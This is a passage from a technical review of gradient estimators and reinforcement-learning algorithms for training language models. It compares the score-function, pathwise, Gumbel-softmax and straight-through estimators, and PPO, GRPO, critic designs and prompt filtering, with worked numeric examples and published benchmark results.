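The score-function gradient avoids the explosion because it never multiplies Jacobians of the environment. Suh and colleagues' bound on its variance depends on the size of the reward, the number of steps and the number of action dimensions, but not on the simulator's derivatives. For a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, they found that the pathwise variance overtakes the score-function variance as the simulation gets longer.

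A long chain can be stable. When Metz and colleagues cut the robot policy's initial weights to a hundredth of their usual size, the Jacobians kept changes roughly the same size and the gradients stayed moderate. Developers can also choose a neural network that is easy to differentiate through, which they can't do with the laws of physics. Memory is still a problem, since plain backpropagation through $N$ steps takes about $N$ times the memory of one step, or about $\sqrt N$ times if the program recomputes intermediate results.

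### Combining the two estimates

A program that has both estimates can average them, with more weight on the less noisy one. If the two are independent and unbiased, the weight that minimises the variance is

$$\alpha=\frac{V_{\text{score}}}{V_{\text{score}}+V_{\text{path}}}$$

on the pathwise estimate and $1-\alpha$ on the other. In the ripple example, with variances of 2 and 50, the pathwise estimate gets a weight of 0.04 and the combined variance is 1.92. In the step example, the measured pathwise variance is zero, so the formula puts all the weight on the estimate that is wrong.

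Suh and colleagues also measure the distance between the two estimates and reduce $\alpha$ when a large distance suggests bias, using a tolerance that the user sets. In the friction and tennis tasks, their method converged slightly faster than the score-function gradient alone.

In a later reply, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reran the same tasks and found the safeguard hard to use. They needed tolerances ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the method often fell back on the score-function gradient even where the slopes were reliable, because it compares the slopes with a score-function estimate that is itself noisy.

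Their alternative looks for rewards that vary more than the slopes can explain. With unit noise and their default setting, and leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, it uses the slopes only if

$$\text{variance of the slopes}\;\geq\;1.4\times\text{variance of the reward}-2\times\|\text{average slope}\|^2$$

For the step reward at $\mu=0$, the left side is 0 and the right side is $1.4\times0.25=0.35$, so the test fails and the program uses the score-function gradient. For the sum of $d$ outputs, the right side is $1.4d-2d$, which is negative, so the test passes. One setting worked on all of Suh and colleagues' tasks.

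Onoda and colleagues then tested whether bias matters on standard robot benchmarks, including Ant and a one-legged hopper with contacts made 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. It apparently didn't, and the main problem was noise. Weighting by variance alone, separately for each time step and action, gave the best results on both robots, and Suh and colleagues' safeguard did no better than ordinary variance weighting. A verifier for language models is closer to the step reward, because the change from fail to pass is a real jump, and weighting by variance can't fix that.

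### Four combinations of reward and generator

Which gradients are usable depends on whether the reward has useful slopes and, separately, on whether the output varies smoothly with the generator's parameters when the noise is held fixed.

| | Smooth generator, such as one for images | Discrete generator, such as a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Differentiable reward**, such as a neural reward model | Pathwise, score-function or a combination | Score-function, or a biased approximation to the pathwise gradient |
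| **Non-differentiable reward**, such as a verifier or a person's rating | Score-function, or pathwise through a learned substitute for the reward | Score-function |

When a neural network scores the output of an image generator, the reward can be differentiated with respect to the generator's parameters. This gives an unbiased pathwise gradient, provided that the reward has no jumps. The pathwise gradient also works when the generator adds no noise, while the score-function method does not, because it has no probabilities to differentiate. Whether the pathwise gradient reduces the number of rollouts depends on how rough the reward is and how many steps the generator takes, and has to be tested by experiment.

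If a person rates the images instead, a developer can't differentiate the rating with respect to the image, but can still use the score-function gradient. The developer could also train a network to imitate the ratings and differentiate that, but the generator might then be trained on gradients that the ratings didn't determine.

When a language model is trained with a verifier, neither the reward nor the sampled output is differentiable, because the reward is either pass or fail and the output consists of discrete tokens. The score-function gradient is still unbiased.

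In the remaining combination, a language model with a neural reward model, sampling prevents the reward model's slopes from reaching the policy's parameters. Those slopes reach only as far as the reward model's input, the list of numbers (called an embedding) that represents each token. The policy's parameters affect the probabilities of tokens, and the sampling step then picks one whole token. With the random draw held fixed, a small change in the probabilities almost always leaves the choice the same, so the slope of the output is zero, which is the same step problem as before but in the generator instead of the reward.

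A more practical obstacle is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If the policy and the reward model come from different model families, one may treat "rewarding" as a single token and the other may split it into "reward" and "ing". A program normally connects them by turning the policy's tokens into text and splitting the text again, but neither step is differentiable. A mixture of two of the policy's tokens isn't text, so the reward model's tokeniser can't split it.

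### Gumbel-softmax

If both models share a tokeniser, or if someone builds a mapping between their tokenisers, training can replace the hard choice of a token with a soft one. The Gumbel-softmax method starts from a sampling procedure that adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability, then takes the token with the highest total. This procedure picks each token with exactly its original probability. The noise is computed as $-\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

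Picking the highest total is the step without a slope, so the method replaces it with a softmax, which turns the totals into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{(\log p_k+g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\log p_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $g_k$ is the Gumbel noise and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how close the weights come to a hard choice. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and uniform draws of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the calculation is:

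| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Gumbel noise | −0.19 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Total | −0.88 | −0.17 | −1.24 |
| Hard choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft weights, $\tau=1$ | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Soft weights, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Soft weights, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

Token B is selected even though A is more probable. Raising A's log-probability by 0.01 doesn't change the hard choice, because A's score is 0.71 below B's, but it does change the soft weights. The reward model then takes as input a blend of the three embeddings using those weights, and backpropagation runs through the whole calculation.

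Blending tokens biases the gradient. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, $-1$ for A, 0 for B and $+1$ for C, and the reward is the square of the embedding, so A and C each have a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. An equal blend of A and C has an embedding of 0, and so a reward of 0. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the resulting gradient is unbiased for the average reward of blends but biased for the average reward of actual tokens.

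Lowering the temperature makes the blends more like tokens, but it also makes the gradient noisier. The gradient becomes nearly zero in most draws and very large in the few where two tokens almost tie, as with the narrow ramp. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which introduced the estimator, therefore recommends starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero.

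Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, had one network describe an image to another using a sequence of invented symbols. When they trained with blends of symbols and tested with real symbols, the rate of successful communication fell by up to 20%.

### The straight-through estimator

In the forward pass, a straight-through estimator gives the reward model the sampled token instead of a blend of tokens. In the backward pass, it computes the reward's gradient at that token, then backpropagates it as if the token had been soft. The most common version, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, uses the gradients of the Gumbel-softmax weights. A simpler version uses the gradients of the token probabilities.

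The reward is now the reward of a real response, but the gradient is still biased. The simpler version makes the bias easy to calculate for the three tokens. Their average embedding is $-0.3$ and their average reward is 0.7. The gradients below are with respect to each token's logit, the raw score that the policy's softmax turns into a probability:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
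| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True gradient | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| Average straight-through gradient | 0.21 | −0.05 | −0.16 |

The straight-through gradient makes C less likely, even though C earns the highest possible reward. More rollouts would reduce the noise in the gradient estimate but leave it pointing in the wrong direction.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) derives the cause of the error. The estimator in effect predicts the reward of each alternative token by extrapolating linearly from the sampled one. At A, the reward's slope is $-2$ and C is 2 units away, so the extrapolated reward for C is $1-4=-3$, while the actual reward is 1. If the reward were a linear function of the embedding, the prediction would be exact and the bias would disappear.

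For straight-through Gumbel-softmax, *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) traces the bias to the gap between the hard embedding in the forward pass and the soft one in the backward pass. A lower temperature narrows that gap, but *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that it also increases the variance.

Straight-through methods need the reward's gradient only at real tokens, so they can use a reward model that was never trained on blends of tokens. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) counts this as an advantage, along with the methods' low variance. But training on real tokens alone doesn't determine how the score should change between their embeddings. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) considers the bias especially serious when the reward is meaningful only for discrete outputs, as is true of any verifier.

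A biased gradient can still be useful if it points roughly the same way as the true gradient. Havrylov and Titov checked this by moving the parameters slightly along the straight-through direction and measuring the change in the loss. After 400 updates, the direction was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time. Networks trained with the straight-through estimator also communicated better than those trained with REINFORCE when messages were longer, but those trained with REINFORCE did better when messages had only one symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggest that low bias mattered more in that easy case and low variance in the others. Their networks learned an invented code from scratch, so the result may not carry over to a large language model and a learned reward.

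In a long response, a token also affects every token after it, and backpropagating through this effect means passing gradients through one sampling step after another. Ordinary policy gradient training doesn't do this, because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed. It does send gradients from later positions to earlier ones through attention, the mechanism by which a language model reads its own previous text. Asadulaev and colleagues base a hypothesis about GRPO on this partial signal.

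### When the reward depends on the policy's own parameters

The derivation of the score-function gradient assumed that a response's reward is a fixed number once the text exists. That fails if the policy helps to compute its own reward. The product rule then gives two terms, as Schulman and colleagues show for the general case:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

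The first term is the usual score-function gradient. The second is the gradient of the reward with the text held fixed, so it needs no relaxed tokens and introduces no bias.

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth et al., 2024) trains a model this way. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, then the same model predicts the answer from that reasoning alone, without seeing the question. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the correct answer, minus the log-probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it after writing its own reasoning. The score-function term makes helpful reasoning more likely, and the direct term makes the model better at predicting the answer from its reasoning.

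Leaving out the direct term can discard much of the gradient. Suppose a one-parameter model writes a useful note with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and, given a useful note, answers correctly with the same probability $p$. The reward is the probability of a correct answer after a useful note and 0 after a useless one, so the expected reward is $p^2$. At $p=0.2$, its derivative with respect to $z$ is 0.064, and the direct term contributes half of that.

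PPO's KL penalty also depends on the policy's parameters, since it contains the logarithm of the policy's probability. The penalty's direct gradient is proportional to $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy, so PPO can omit this term without biasing the gradient estimate.

GRPO's penalty is different. GRPO differentiates the penalty $D$ directly and has no score-function term for it. With tokens sampled from the current policy, the average of that direct gradient is

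$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta D\big]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big]=-\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. This is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence measured from the reference model to the policy, whereas PPO penalises the divergence from the policy to the reference model. The two nearly coincide while the models are close. As they drift apart, GRPO's version penalises the policy more for abandoning tokens that the reference model likes, and less for adopting tokens that the reference model considers unlikely.

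## Experiments that compare algorithms and kinds of feedback at equal budgets

If a group of 8 rollouts gives nearly as good a baseline as the true expected reward, then switching between PPO, RLOO and GRPO should make little difference. A critic could still do better by giving different tokens different credit, if its predictions are accurate enough. Researchers have tested both ideas by comparing algorithms on the same model and task, usually with the same number of rollouts.

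### PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argued early on for REINFORCE and RLOO, with learned reward models and short responses. More recent comparisons mostly use verifiers. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on Python exercises and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) ran both PPO and GRPO for 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 30,000 mathematics problems with 8 rollouts each. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write long chains of reasoning.

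| Source | Model | Test | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | HumanEval | 39.0% | 37.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-Qwen2.5, 1.5B | HumanEval | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-Qwen2.5, 7B | HumanEval | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| *Societies of Thought* | Qwen2.5, 3B | Countdown (reward) | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 7 mathematics tests | 34.6% | 35.4% |
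| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 7 mathematics tests | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| *PPO's Collapse* | Qwen, 32B | AIME, a school competition | 5.6% | 35.8% |

The first six gaps are all below two points, and the three on HumanEval amount to three, one and one problems. The scores are reported without their spread over training seeds, so gaps this small don't show which method is better. The gap in the last row is larger, and the critic caused it.

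The best evidence that the choice of baseline matters little comes from *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), in which Zheng, Su and colleagues trained models with GRPO and REINFORCE++ as comparisons for a new reward. REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. They trained each method ten times with different seeds, and every run used 819,200 rollouts (400 steps of 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each). Averaged over four competition benchmarks, both methods solved 5.3% of problems on the first try with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On single benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.5 to 1.4 points, about as large as many of the improvements that papers report from one run.

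Dr. GRPO also performs about as well as GRPO. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) trained two models on the harder levels of MATH with 8 rollouts per prompt and averaged three runs per method. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.2% with GRPO, 46.0% with Dr. GRPO and 45.2% with RLOO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.9%, 83.5% and 83.6%, in the same order. The largest of these gaps is four problems. Dr. GRPO also did no worse on the AIME, where both models failed most problems, although Bay and Yearick's simulation had suggested that hard prompts would stall without division by the standard deviation. The AIME is a weak test of this, since each year's exam has only 30 problems. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so length normalisation could make little difference.

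The algorithms don't tie on every task. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. REINFORCE was the most accurate overall, and GRPO runs often collapsed while REINFORCE and PPO converged. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that need one fact but worse on questions that need several.

### Why plain PPO fails on long responses

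*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* attributes the collapse to two common choices in PPO training. The first is initialising the critic from a reward model. Because the reward model was trained to score finished responses, the critic's predictions for unfinished ones start out biased. The second is the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, which makes training depend on those predictions because the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end, and practically none 1,000 places before it.

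Value pretraining addresses the bad start by training the critic before the policy. The policy stays fixed and generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards. About 100 steps worked best. Decoupled GAE addresses the fading reward by using $\lambda=1$ to train the critic, so that it learns from actual outcomes, and keeping $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy's advantages. Value pretraining alone raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 29.4%. With both changes, PPO beat GRPO.

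*VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes and also made $\lambda$ depend on the length of the response. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, use the same idea in the form

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

where $L$ is the response's length in tokens. With their setting of $\alpha=0.4$, the final reward has a weight of about 8% in the first token's advantage, whether the response has 500 tokens or 20,000.

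Qi and colleagues looked for other faults with an easy test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach a reward of nearly 1. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, but replacing its clipping rule prevented this. PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so with $\varepsilon=0.2$ a token can rise from 0.50 to 0.60, but one that starts at 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. The replacement limits the absolute change by the same amount for every token.

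Qi and colleagues also limited the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, because an ordinary critic can predict a value of 1.5 when the reward is never above 1. They also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. Once the policy solves nearly every task, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise, and the division scales that noise up to the same size as advantages from earlier in training.

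They then trained on about 40,300 problems with responses of up to 24,000 tokens, and compared their critic with Dr. GRPO at the same number of rollouts per iteration. Training with the critic gave higher training reward and higher scores on AIME 2025. But the critic used one rollout per prompt and Dr. GRPO used 16, so the critic's batches contained 16 times as many distinct prompts. By Gong and colleagues' error formula, that alone can reduce the noise in the gradient. The new recipe also outperformed a conventional critic with one rollout per prompt, which is a cleaner comparison.

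### Whether critics can tell good steps from bad ones

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces only the critic in PPO. It estimates each reasoning step's advantage by comparing the success rate of $K$ continuations sampled before the step with that of $K$ sampled after it.

The VinePPO paper compares methods by training RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and GSM8K, with 64 training rollouts per question for every method. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO. The tuning favoured PPO, if anything, because VinePPO used the settings found in an extensive search for good PPO settings.

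The equal budget doesn't count VinePPO's continuations, however. At the default $K=9$, a response with 8 equally long steps needs 72 continuations, which contain about as many tokens as 40 full responses. VinePPO therefore generates far more tokens than the 64 rollouts contain. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7B model and up to five times as long for the 1.1B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster for the 7B model and 3 times faster for the 1.1B model, because it needed 2.8 and 9 times fewer training steps. These solutions were short by current standards. With rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens, generation already takes most of the time, so VinePPO could easily take longer than PPO to reach the same accuracy.

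The same experiments show that PPO's critic was poor at ranking possible next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated each true value from 256 continuations, then tested whether the critic could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training it did hardly better than chance. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which people usually take as a sign of a good critic. A critic can get such a score by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps on the same problem.

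Two years later, Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in Qwen3-8B. They divided each response into tenths and checked whether the critic correctly predicted if the success rate would rise or fall from one point to the next. PPO's critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

Their alternative, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), starts from Bayes' rule. A token that is 9 times as common in successful responses as in failed ones multiplies the odds of success by 9, which raises a value of 0.5 to 0.9. These updates add up in log-odds, so TPPO's critic outputs one number per token and sums these numbers to get the current value. It learns from the same final rewards as PPO's critic and needs no extra rollouts.

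With 8 rollouts per prompt, TPPO's accuracy on the seven mathematics tests averaged 41.6% with the 4B model and 45.9% with the 8B model, respectively 7.0 and 8.4 points above PPO. With one rollout per prompt and the 8B model, TPPO reached 44.9% and PPO 37.4%.

It is less clear that better tracking explains these gains. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained only the critics, TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. They also report that TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's, but this may be weak evidence of better tracking. At $\lambda=1$ the advantage is the reward minus the predicted value. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the prediction always lies in between, as TPPO's does, the sign depends only on the reward and is always correct. PPO's advantages can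 have the wrong sign because its critic can predict values outside that range, a fault Qi and colleagues fixed with a bound. In an ablation, bounding the PPO critic and changing its loss recovered part of the gain, though TPPO stayed ahead.

Giving the critic information that the policy doesn't have appears to help more. The critic is used only in training, so it can read the reference answer even though that answer isn't available at test time. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a critic with privileged information had a mean squared error of about 0.05 near the end of a response, compared with 0.15 for PPO's critic. When used to pick the most promising of several partial responses to one prompt, it scored about 50% after correction for chance, compared with 15% for PPO's critic. Qi and colleagues found that a critic with the reference answer sped up learning on their small dataset, but that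 accuracy on new problems also peaked earlier and then fell.

### Stopping before the end of a response

With a good enough critic, the policy doesn't have to finish every response. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Critic More* on olympiad proofs, where a full attempt could run to 50,000 tokens. Their algorithm, AC2, takes a partial proof from an earlier rollout and samples several continuations of at most 10,000 tokens each. The same model then acts as the critic, prompted to predict each extended proof's expected score between 0 and 1. A continuation's advantage is its predicted score minus the group's average.

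AC2 does this only for problems where the critic's recent predictions have been accurate and the policy has produced at least one correct proof, which the critic receives as input. For all other problems, it finishes the rollouts and uses real rewards.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GRPO's score on IMO-ProofBench peaked at 18.5% after 120 steps. AC2 passed that after 90 steps and peaked at 20.6%. It matched GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. Fewer steps account for a factor of 1.3, and shorter continuations for the remaining 1.9. When Wen and colleagues cut the continuations to 2,000 tokens, progress stalled earlier. That fits with the near-chance results above, where the critic had to judge stretches of at most about 800 tokens, a much harder task than judging 10,000 tokens of work with a correct proof at hand.

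Hwang and Kim's PS-PPO generates every rollout in full but saves computation by computing the gradient only for tokens before a random cutoff. Unlike standard PPO, it has no critic. If a token has a 25% chance of falling before the cutoff, its gradient is multiplied by 4 when it does, so the average gradient stays the same. The random cutoff adds noise, which the method limits by cutting mostly where the outcome is already predictable from the text so far.

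With an average cutoff of 128 tokens, PS-PPO scored 47.6% on MATH-500 with Llama and 85.0% with Qwen, about the same as DAPO's 46.8% and 85.2%. Each update took 1.77 seconds, compared with 3.23 for DAPO. At a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, updates took 2.39 seconds with PS-PPO and 7.78 with DAPO. These faster updates don't make PS-PPO more efficient per rollout, and the timings exclude generation. If generation takes 80% of a training step, cutting update time by 45% shortens the whole step by only 9%.

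### How tuning affects the ranking

Methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. *SPPO* (2026) uses one rollout per prompt and a critic that predicts a single success rate for the whole response. In that paper's tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SPPO averaged 48.1% and GRPO with groups of 8 averaged 47.1%. When Wang and colleagues ran SPPO as a baseline, it scored 0.2 points above GRPO with the 4B model and 0.5 points below it with the 8B model. In the same runs, *VAPO*, with its repaired critic, scored 32.0% with the 4B model, below plain PPO's 34.6%. The improvements may depend on model size and response length, or the methods may have been tuned less carefully as baselines than in their original papers.

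*SPPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, and that combination had the highest average of all, 58.6%. If this result holds more widely, using a critic needn't double the memory.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) made a more careful comparison, with five seeds per method and 16 rollouts per update. It tested CompPO, which uses the network's architecture to assign credit to tokens, against GRPO. CompPO's best accuracy was 61.7% (95% confidence interval 61.3 to 62.1), and GRPO's was 56.2% (55.6 to 56.9). The gap was 5.4 to 6.8 points across three learning rates, with the best KL penalty for each method at each rate.

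An equal budget can still put one algorithm at a disadvantage. GRPO had to divide its 16 rollouts into four groups of 4, and at a success rate of 0.1 only 34% of such groups contain both successes and failures, compared with 57% of groups of 8. The paper ran GRPO once with groups of 8 as a check, but a single run doesn't provide a confidence interval.

Nearly all of these comparisons use Qwen models and mathematics problems. GRPO tied on mathematics but often collapsed on search tasks, so the rankings may well change with other models and tasks.

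### Feedback on every token

The methods so far learn from one reward per rollout and differ in how they use it. Others add information, which makes equal rollouts a less fair basis for comparison:

| Method | Added information | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | None beyond more verifier results | 9 continuations per reasoning step |
| Critic with privileged information | Reference answers or solutions | Training the critic |
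| Process reward model | Judgements of individual steps | Labels, and another model to run |
| On-policy distillation | A teacher's token probabilities | One teacher pass per rollout |
| Self-distillation from written feedback | Error messages or critiques | A second pass by the policy |
| Gradient-aligned reward | Expert solutions | 8.3% more time per step |

VinePPO's advantages are process rewards computed from outcomes, the kind Jia and colleagues proved safe to use. Its results are good evidence that correct credit for each step speeds up learning. A trained process reward model doesn't require sampling continuations, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it needs either many expert labels or automatic labels for a fixed set of responses, which the policy's responses soon stop resembling.

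On-policy distillation replaces the verifier with a stronger model, the teacher. The policy writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token with probability 0.2 under the policy gets $+1.1$ if the teacher's probability for it is 0.6, and $-3.0$ if it is 0.01. A 5,000-token rollout yields 5,000 such numbers, so the limit of one bit per rollout doesn't apply. The teacher only has to compute probabilities for the tokens in the response, which is much faster than generating a response.

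This method requires a teacher that has already been trained. The policy can at best match the teacher, so a laboratory can't use it alone to surpass its strongest model. A comparison with GRPO at equal rollouts therefore measures the value of having a teacher at least as much as the merits of the algorithm. A comparison of total compute would also have to include the teacher's passes and, if the teacher was trained only for this purpose, its training.

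Self-distillation uses the policy as its own teacher by adding feedback to its prompt. Suppose a program fails with an error message that names line 12. A verifier reduces this to a reward of 0. Self-distillation adds the message to the prompt and recomputes the policy's probability for each token in the program, which gives the teacher's probabilities. If a token on line 12 drops from 0.5 to 0.05, its advantage is $-2.3$, while the advantages of tokens on unaffected lines stay near zero. The method needs an environment that returns informative messages and a policy that can already use them, because every advantage is zero if the message doesn't change the probabilities.

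### Separating correct responses from each other

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO treats all correct responses to a prompt alike. Zheng and colleagues' gradient-aligned reward (GAR) ranks them by similarity to an expert's solution. Many mathematics datasets already include such solutions.

To measure similarity, GAR computes how the loss on a response would change with each dimension of the network's last hidden layer, multiplies by that dimension's activation, and averages over tokens. It does the same for the expert solution and takes the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two vectors. A correct response then earns

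$$r=1+0.5\,\max(0,\;c-\bar c)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine of the correct responses in the group. Wrong responses still earn 0, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting that applies to all responses. On six problems with several known methods of solution, responses that used the expert's method had an average cosine of 0.45, and correct responses that used another method had 0.13.

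GRPO can amplify this small bonus when it normalizes rewards within each group. If all responses in a group are correct, half with a cosine of 0.45 and half with 0.13, the rewards are 1.08 and 1.00. Their standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. GRPO would then discourage the unconventional correct solutions as strongly as it discourages wrong answers in a group split evenly between correct and wrong answers.

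In the ten-seed experiment, adding GAR to GRPO raised average first-try accuracy on the four benchmarks from 5.3% to 6.4% with the 4B model and from 5.9% to 7.1% with the 8B model. Accuracy within 16 tries also rose, so any loss of variety was too small to reduce the number of problems the model could solve. More detailed feedback doesn't always help. Grad2Reward, which derives dense rewards from a judge model's gradients, averaged slightly below GRPO with both models and made each step take 43.7% longer.

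Zheng and colleagues state that every improvement from GAR is statistically significant in a paired test. This seems doubtful for the smallest improvement, though the larger ones look more reliable. The smallest was on IMO-AnswerBench with the 4B model, where GAR raised REINFORCE++ from 6.86% to 7.05%, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.7 between seeds. Over ten pairs of runs, a gain of 0.19 points is significant only if the paired scores have a correlation of about 0.95 or more, which would be surprising for separately trained models.

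None of the competing methods used the expert solutions, so the experiment shows that a model trained with those solutions and GAR beats one trained without them. A supervised stage on the same 10,000 solutions before GRPO would be the natural control for testing whether GAR is a good way to use them.

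## Experiments on choosing prompts and reusing rollouts

A training program can also get by with fewer rollouts if it chooses more useful prompts or keeps training on old rollouts. Generating a rollout takes the same compute whether the program learns from it or discards it, so a fair comparison counts the discarded rollouts too.

### Discarding groups after sampling them

A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward provides no learning signal for GRPO, and such groups become more common as the policy starts to solve some prompts every time. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters them out with dynamic sampling. It generates 16 rollouts for each prompt, discards the groups that are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing prompts until mixed groups fill the batch.

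A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. DAPO makes five changes to GRPO. The first four raised the score to 42%, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised it to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model, and DAPO passed that score in half as many optimiser steps.

Counting training steps overstates this method's efficiency because it leaves out the discarded rollouts. If half of all groups are uniform, each full batch takes twice as many rollouts, so a run with half the steps saves no rollouts, assuming equal batch sizes. The baseline at 42% also generated fewer rollouts per step than the final version. Discarding uniform groups only rescales the average gradient, so much of the gain may come from having more mixed groups in each batch, which a larger ordinary batch would also provide.

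Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* that generating rollouts took 192 seconds per step with DAPO and 104 seconds with GRPO. These measurements suggest that DAPO's extra sampling can slow training. *DAPO* argues that it need not, because in a synchronised system every processor waits for the longest responses anyway.

### Predicting difficulty before sampling

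Zhao and colleagues' own method, DEPO, tries to reject unhelpful prompts before generating any answers. A small classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, predicts the policy's success rate on each question. For the first 100 steps, the classifier learns from the rewards that GRPO collects and doesn't filter any prompts. After that, DEPO trains the policy only on prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. If the predictions were exact, at least 83% of groups of 8 would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

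The classifier rejected about 41% of candidate prompts. Each run below trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. DAPO generated additional rollouts that it discarded. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

| Method | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

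The last row and the DAPO row differ only in when the program filters, so they give the cleanest comparison. Filtering beforehand gave slightly higher accuracy with 41% less computation. The table has no DAPO run without a filter, so it doesn't show how much filtering itself contributes.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was 0.3 points when training on DAPO-Math-17K, where most problems already suited the model, and 0.8 and 1.5 points when training on two datasets with more problems that were too easy or too hard. More than half of the 1.5 points came from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems.

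The classifier can also be wrong. Once filtering begins, it gets new training data only for prompts it accepts, so it might keep rejecting a prompt that the policy has since learned to solve. Zhao and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively lowered accuracy.

### Choosing prompts by their gradients

A success rate near 0.5 guarantees a strong signal, but the signal may be worthless if the grader is faulty. For example, a grader that marks answers right or wrong at random, with equal probability, gives every prompt a success rate of 0.5. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses prompts by the direction of their gradients. The method needs a small, trusted validation set that resembles the task of interest. Every 10 steps, it estimates the average policy gradient on that set and a gradient for each candidate prompt, then keeps the prompts whose gradients make the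 smallest angle with the validation gradient.

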